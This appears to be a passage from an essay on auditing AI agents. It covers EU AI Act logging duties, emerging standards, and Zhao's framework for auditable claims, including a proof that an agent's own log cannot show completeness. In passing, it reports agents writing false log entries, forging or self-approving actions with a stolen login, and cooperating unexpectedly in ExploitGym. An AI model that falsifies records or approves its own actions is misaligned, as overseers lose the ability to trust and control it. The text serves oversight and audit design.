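The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

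Older systems are also partly exempt. If a provider puts an agent into service for an Annex III use in November 2027, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An older agent could therefore stay exempt after its model is replaced, unless the replacement counts as a significant change. It should count as one, at least for record-keeping, because in the Hearsay experiment the same harness produced far more misleading records with some models than with others.

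### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor the draft European standards define the term. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess compliance. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover agents, because an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an AI system.

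Whether a system is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a regulated product such as a medical device needs an outside safety assessment, Annex I covers the product and any AI system that serves as its safety component. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

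An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't, because repaying customers for late deliveries is not a listed use. Writing software isn't listed either. Most of the agents in the incidents and advisories described so far would fall outside the logging rules. Other rules may still cover them, such as the transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 to systems that interact with people.

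The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit providers' room to avoid the high-risk class. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that buys a general agent and turns it into a recruitment tool can itself take on the provider's duties.

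Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human approval step or dividing the work among several agents doesn't lower a system's risk class. Agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work can still be exempt, unless they profile people.

The guidelines are a draft and won't bind anyone even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the courts agree with them, a coding agent advertised for every kind of office work could be high-risk, while a technically identical one with a clear, consistent limit on its use would not be. This distinction makes sense for a law about harm to people's rights, but it is a poor guide to which agents need trustworthy records, because both products can delete the same files.

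Even for high-risk systems, Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require tamper-evident logs or an independent record, and Article 12 covers relevant events, not every action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises the usual way of complying, which is to log inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. It argues that these logs miss many serious failures that arise between people and systems, for instance when nobody is sure who was supposed to check a result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This is the right place to start for record-keeping, because nobody can check that a log is complete without knowing every route an action could take.

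### The state of the standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A *harmonised standard* is one prepared at the EU's request and published in its Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to one, the Act presumes that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard by then, on quality management.

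According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval at the end of September 2026, and the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage. Neither is currently binding. Zhao could not obtain either text, so it remains unclear whether the standards require completeness, tamper evidence or an independent record.

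The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working-group draft, AIMS, on managing agents' identities and permissions. The September 2026 version states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident" and calls for enough information to reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. The seven fields it requires as a minimum include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a log could meet that minimum and still not show who received an email the agent sent. These requirements apply only to developers who choose to implement the draft.

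OWASP's list of the ten main security risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, also recommends that developers log those details. The list is voluntary guidance.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has wider support than the technical drafts but is less specific. It came out of a meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, including auditability, legibility and human oversight. Apart from Article 14, the legibility principle is the closest thing in these documents to a call for an accurate display. The consensus describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document", so it is not binding.

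Only the AI Act will have legal force, and it is vaguer about records than the non-binding drafts. Zhao recommends that future guidance also require companies to name a second system, such as a mail gateway, to keep its own record of each kind of consequential action, and to compare that record routinely with the agent's. This would require an independent record, which I would rank above tamper evidence if a standards body could include only one.

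### From records to claims

Laws and standards specify what a system should record, but a customer, buyer or court usually wants to know whether a company's claim is true.

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, including its version
- the scope, meaning which actions and what period the claim covers
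- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The idea comes from accounting, where an auditor must ask, before accepting certain engagements, whether there are suitable criteria to judge against and whether the necessary evidence will be available. Setting the rule in advance also stops a company from choosing whichever definition of "approved" its records satisfy.

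The claim "Our agent is safe" fails the test immediately. OpenAI's assurance about the logs its monitors read also fails, because OpenAI didn't say which logs they are or who writes them.

Zhao applies the test to six claims that companies commonly make. The right-hand column below matters as much as the middle one.

| Claim | What would settle it | What the records can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Run records whose model, tool and control versions match those in force | That the documentation covers the controls around the model |
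| Every external action is logged | A match in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action avoided every recorded route |
| A person approves every external transmission | An approval on a separate server that covers the exact action and was valid when it ran | What the person understood |
| The agent follows our policy | The policy's text and version, checked against records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "disclose nothing that identifies a person" |
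| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hashes checked against a checkpoint held elsewhere, plus an independent record | That nobody could tamper with the log, or that no event escaped both records |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | A named version, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | That it will work equally well somewhere new |

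A buyer who sees only a detection method's overall benchmark score may have little idea how much the method improves on flagging everything. CatchBench scores methods for flagging agents that have more permissions than they need. Zhao, who helped create the benchmark, reran it on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A method based on OWASP's guidance scored 0.654 overall, where 1 is perfect, but flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On two of the six sources, flagging everything did slightly better than the method.

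### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao's main example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to people. Zhao invented the records to teach the method, so they are not measurements, but the situations in them are realistic.

The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The claim doesn't specify a policy, period or record, so Zhao rewrites it to make it auditable. The new version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires each email to have a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

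Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log of what it sent, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint. The authorization server logs the permissions granted. All outgoing email must pass through the mail gateway, which logs each delivery and calculates the attachment's hash itself.

The rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that the agent sent even one email that broke the policy. It is *supported* if they show that the auditor has every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

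| What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, since settings don't show what the agent sent |
| An email with a grant approved at 10:02:11 and delivered at 10:02:15, to the same recipient with the same attachment | This email complied, but the others remain to be checked |
| An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window and no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
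| An email whose log entry names no grant, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email, because a grant may have existed |
| Four emails in the gateway's log and three in the agent's, which passes every integrity check | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

The press email alone is enough to make the claim fail, even if the auditor verified every other email in March. This verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the period when somebody could have approved a grant. If an hour of that period is missing, as in the next row, the lack of a recorded grant doesn't show that nobody approved one.

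The firm could reasonably object to the original sentence, because a person did approve the press email by clicking "confirm" in the chat window. Zhao accepts that the verdict doesn't rule out that the user meant to send the email. But it does show that the firm can't produce the kind of approval its own policy demands. The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original in a way that would worry me as a customer. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email, instead of attaching it, without violating the claim.

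For the auditor to find the March claim supported, the records would have to meet several conditions:

- No external email can leave the firm without passing the gateway, and the gateway's log for March is complete.
- The gateway records which program sent each email, so that the auditor can separate the agent's messages from those of people using the same account.
- Every email with an attachment matches a grant that a person approved beforehand, for the same recipient and the same file.

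Zhao also suggests that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. This would have kept the press email from leaving the firm, which would have been better for everyone than reliably establishing afterward that it was sent.

When missing records make a claim undecidable, the firm that lost them can't be shown to have broken it, so careless firms may fare better than careful ones. Zhao partly addresses this by proposing that auditors report a lost log as a failing in its own right. Buyers can go further by writing a contract that treats any claim the supplier can't support as a breach.

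Article 26 of the AI Act covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates. On that wording, a deployer would have to keep the agent's log for six months but could delete the gateway's log after one month, unless the law treats the gateway as part of the system. The law may therefore not require anyone to keep the records most likely to settle the claim.

### Approvals on a separate server

The press email and the approved one differ mainly in who recorded the approval. Software on the agent's side records a click in the chat window, so a faulty or compromised agent could produce the same record without anyone clicking. The AIMS draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server.

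To make a grant, the person signs in to a server that the agent doesn't control and approves a particular permission. The server logs who approved it and when, and issues a token that other systems can verify. AIMS separates these grants from permissions that an agent obtains on its own behalf, which the firm's policy doesn't count as human approval.

A grant worded "may send email" would cover the press email as well as the approved one. The policy in the example avoids this by requiring the recipient and the file's hash. Weng's prototype gets the same protection by binding an approval to the exact action.

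Zhao argues that having a person approve each action separately, as some people would prefer, may encourage automation bias, and that one grant can list several documents for one recipient and still be easy to check. Anthropic's paid testers quickly stopped noticing dangerous commands, so grouping approvals seems sensible if each group is small enough to read.

The server's log shows that somebody used an account to approve an action. It can't show what the person saw on the screen or understood, and a misleading prompt can produce a valid grant.

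### Why the agent's own log can't prove completeness

The gateway in the example is not an optional extra. Zhao proves that without some such record, no honest auditor could ever find the claim supported, however good the agent's log is. The argument is short:

1. Take any log that the agent might hand over in which every email has a valid grant. Suppose that the agent sent no other emails, so the claim is true.
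2. Now imagine a second history that is the same except that the agent also sent one email without a grant and left it out of the log. In this history the claim is false.
3. The two logs are identical, character for character.
4. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable".
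5. Anyone can construct the second history for any log of this kind, so no such log can ever earn the verdict "supported".

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's log don't help, because they verify equally well in both histories.

The argument fails at the third step when the gateway is in place, because the gateway would log the extra email and the two histories would leave different records. The Hearsay experiment found the same difference in practice between a hash chain and an outside ledger.

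The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's side records them, any log showing that a person approved an email could also have been produced when nobody did.

Proving a claim false is much easier than supporting it, because one counterexample is enough, while support has to rule out every possible exception. For example, an agent's own log can be enough to show what it sent, and a complete list of grants can show that nobody approved it.

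### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on a simplified model of the people and systems involved, in which the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. That assumption is generous, since OpenAI's agents wrote false entries in July. It doesn't weaken the proof, because an agent that could also invent entries would give the auditor even less reliable evidence. It matters more for the press email, which the auditor attributes to the agent partly because the agent's own log lists it. If that entry were invented, a person could have sent the email.

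The model also assumes that the independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. In the example, though, the firm's identity team exports the server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's. Both groups are independent of the agent and the people who run it, which is enough for an internal audit. A customer who suspects the whole firm would want confirmation of the deliveries from the recipients' mail servers or another company.

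Another assumption is that an approval from someone's account came from that person. An agent that had stolen a login could approve its own emails, and the server would log each approval as genuine. The July incident makes this plausible.

Finally, Zhao requires a verdict that is never wrong. Professional auditors neither meet that standard nor claim to. They examine samples and ignore errors too small to matter, practices that Zhao deliberately leaves aside. The proof therefore rules out certainty but not reasonable confidence. Planted test actions, for instance, can still give an overseer good reason to trust a log more.

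An independent record makes it possible to support a claim but doesn't guarantee it, since an email might leave by a route that avoids the gateway. Zhao hasn't yet tested how well auditors would apply the method, but proposes an experiment in which researchers plant known violations, remove some of the records and count the auditors' correct and incorrect verdicts.

### The case against recording more

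The records that make an agent easier to check can also expose private information about the people it deals with, including customers' messages, colleagues' names and the contents of private files. An independent record may duplicate all of this on another system, where anyone who breaks in would find it already organised.

The interaction logs proposed to fill the gap in Article 12 would record the overseers' own behavior, including who hesitated, who approved and how quickly. These logs could reveal that nobody was really checking. But employers could also use them to monitor staff, and overseers who know that may start trying to look diligent in the log.

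European data protection law limits how long a company can keep personal data. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a legal baseline for retention schedules, which gives companies a clear reason to keep them that long. A company needs a separate justification to keep them for years in case somebody disputes a claim. But six months may be too short. If a client first learns in November that a document went to the press in March, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

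Measurements of several recorders show that they add little computing time, but they create substantial work for staff. Somebody has to run the gateway, update the matching rules, investigate mismatches and answer requests for access. A small company with one refund agent could reasonably object if record-keeping took more work than the refunds. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because complying with them had become more burdensome than expected.

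Deciding first which claims the records must settle removes much of the difficulty. Zhao advises that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the email claim, the gateway needs to record the sender, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment, but not the attachment itself. If the firm still has a copy of the file, it can use the hash to prove which file it sent, without storing every document twice. It can also stop collecting anything that no claim requires.

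I think this is right for routine work, where a company knows in advance what it will have to answer for, but it works less well for surprises. Nobody running ExploitGym planned to support a claim about whether agents would cooperate through a package store, and METR's investigators relied on detailed reasoning and messages that a minimal log would have left out. A hash would not have helped them either, because they had to read what the agents wrote. For powerful agents under test, which handle little customer data and can do unexpected damage, it is better to record almost everything, restrict who can read it and delete it on a fixed date unless an investigation is open. The refund agent's log needs only the amount, the recipient, the approval and the bank's own record of the payment, kept for as long as a customer can dispute it.
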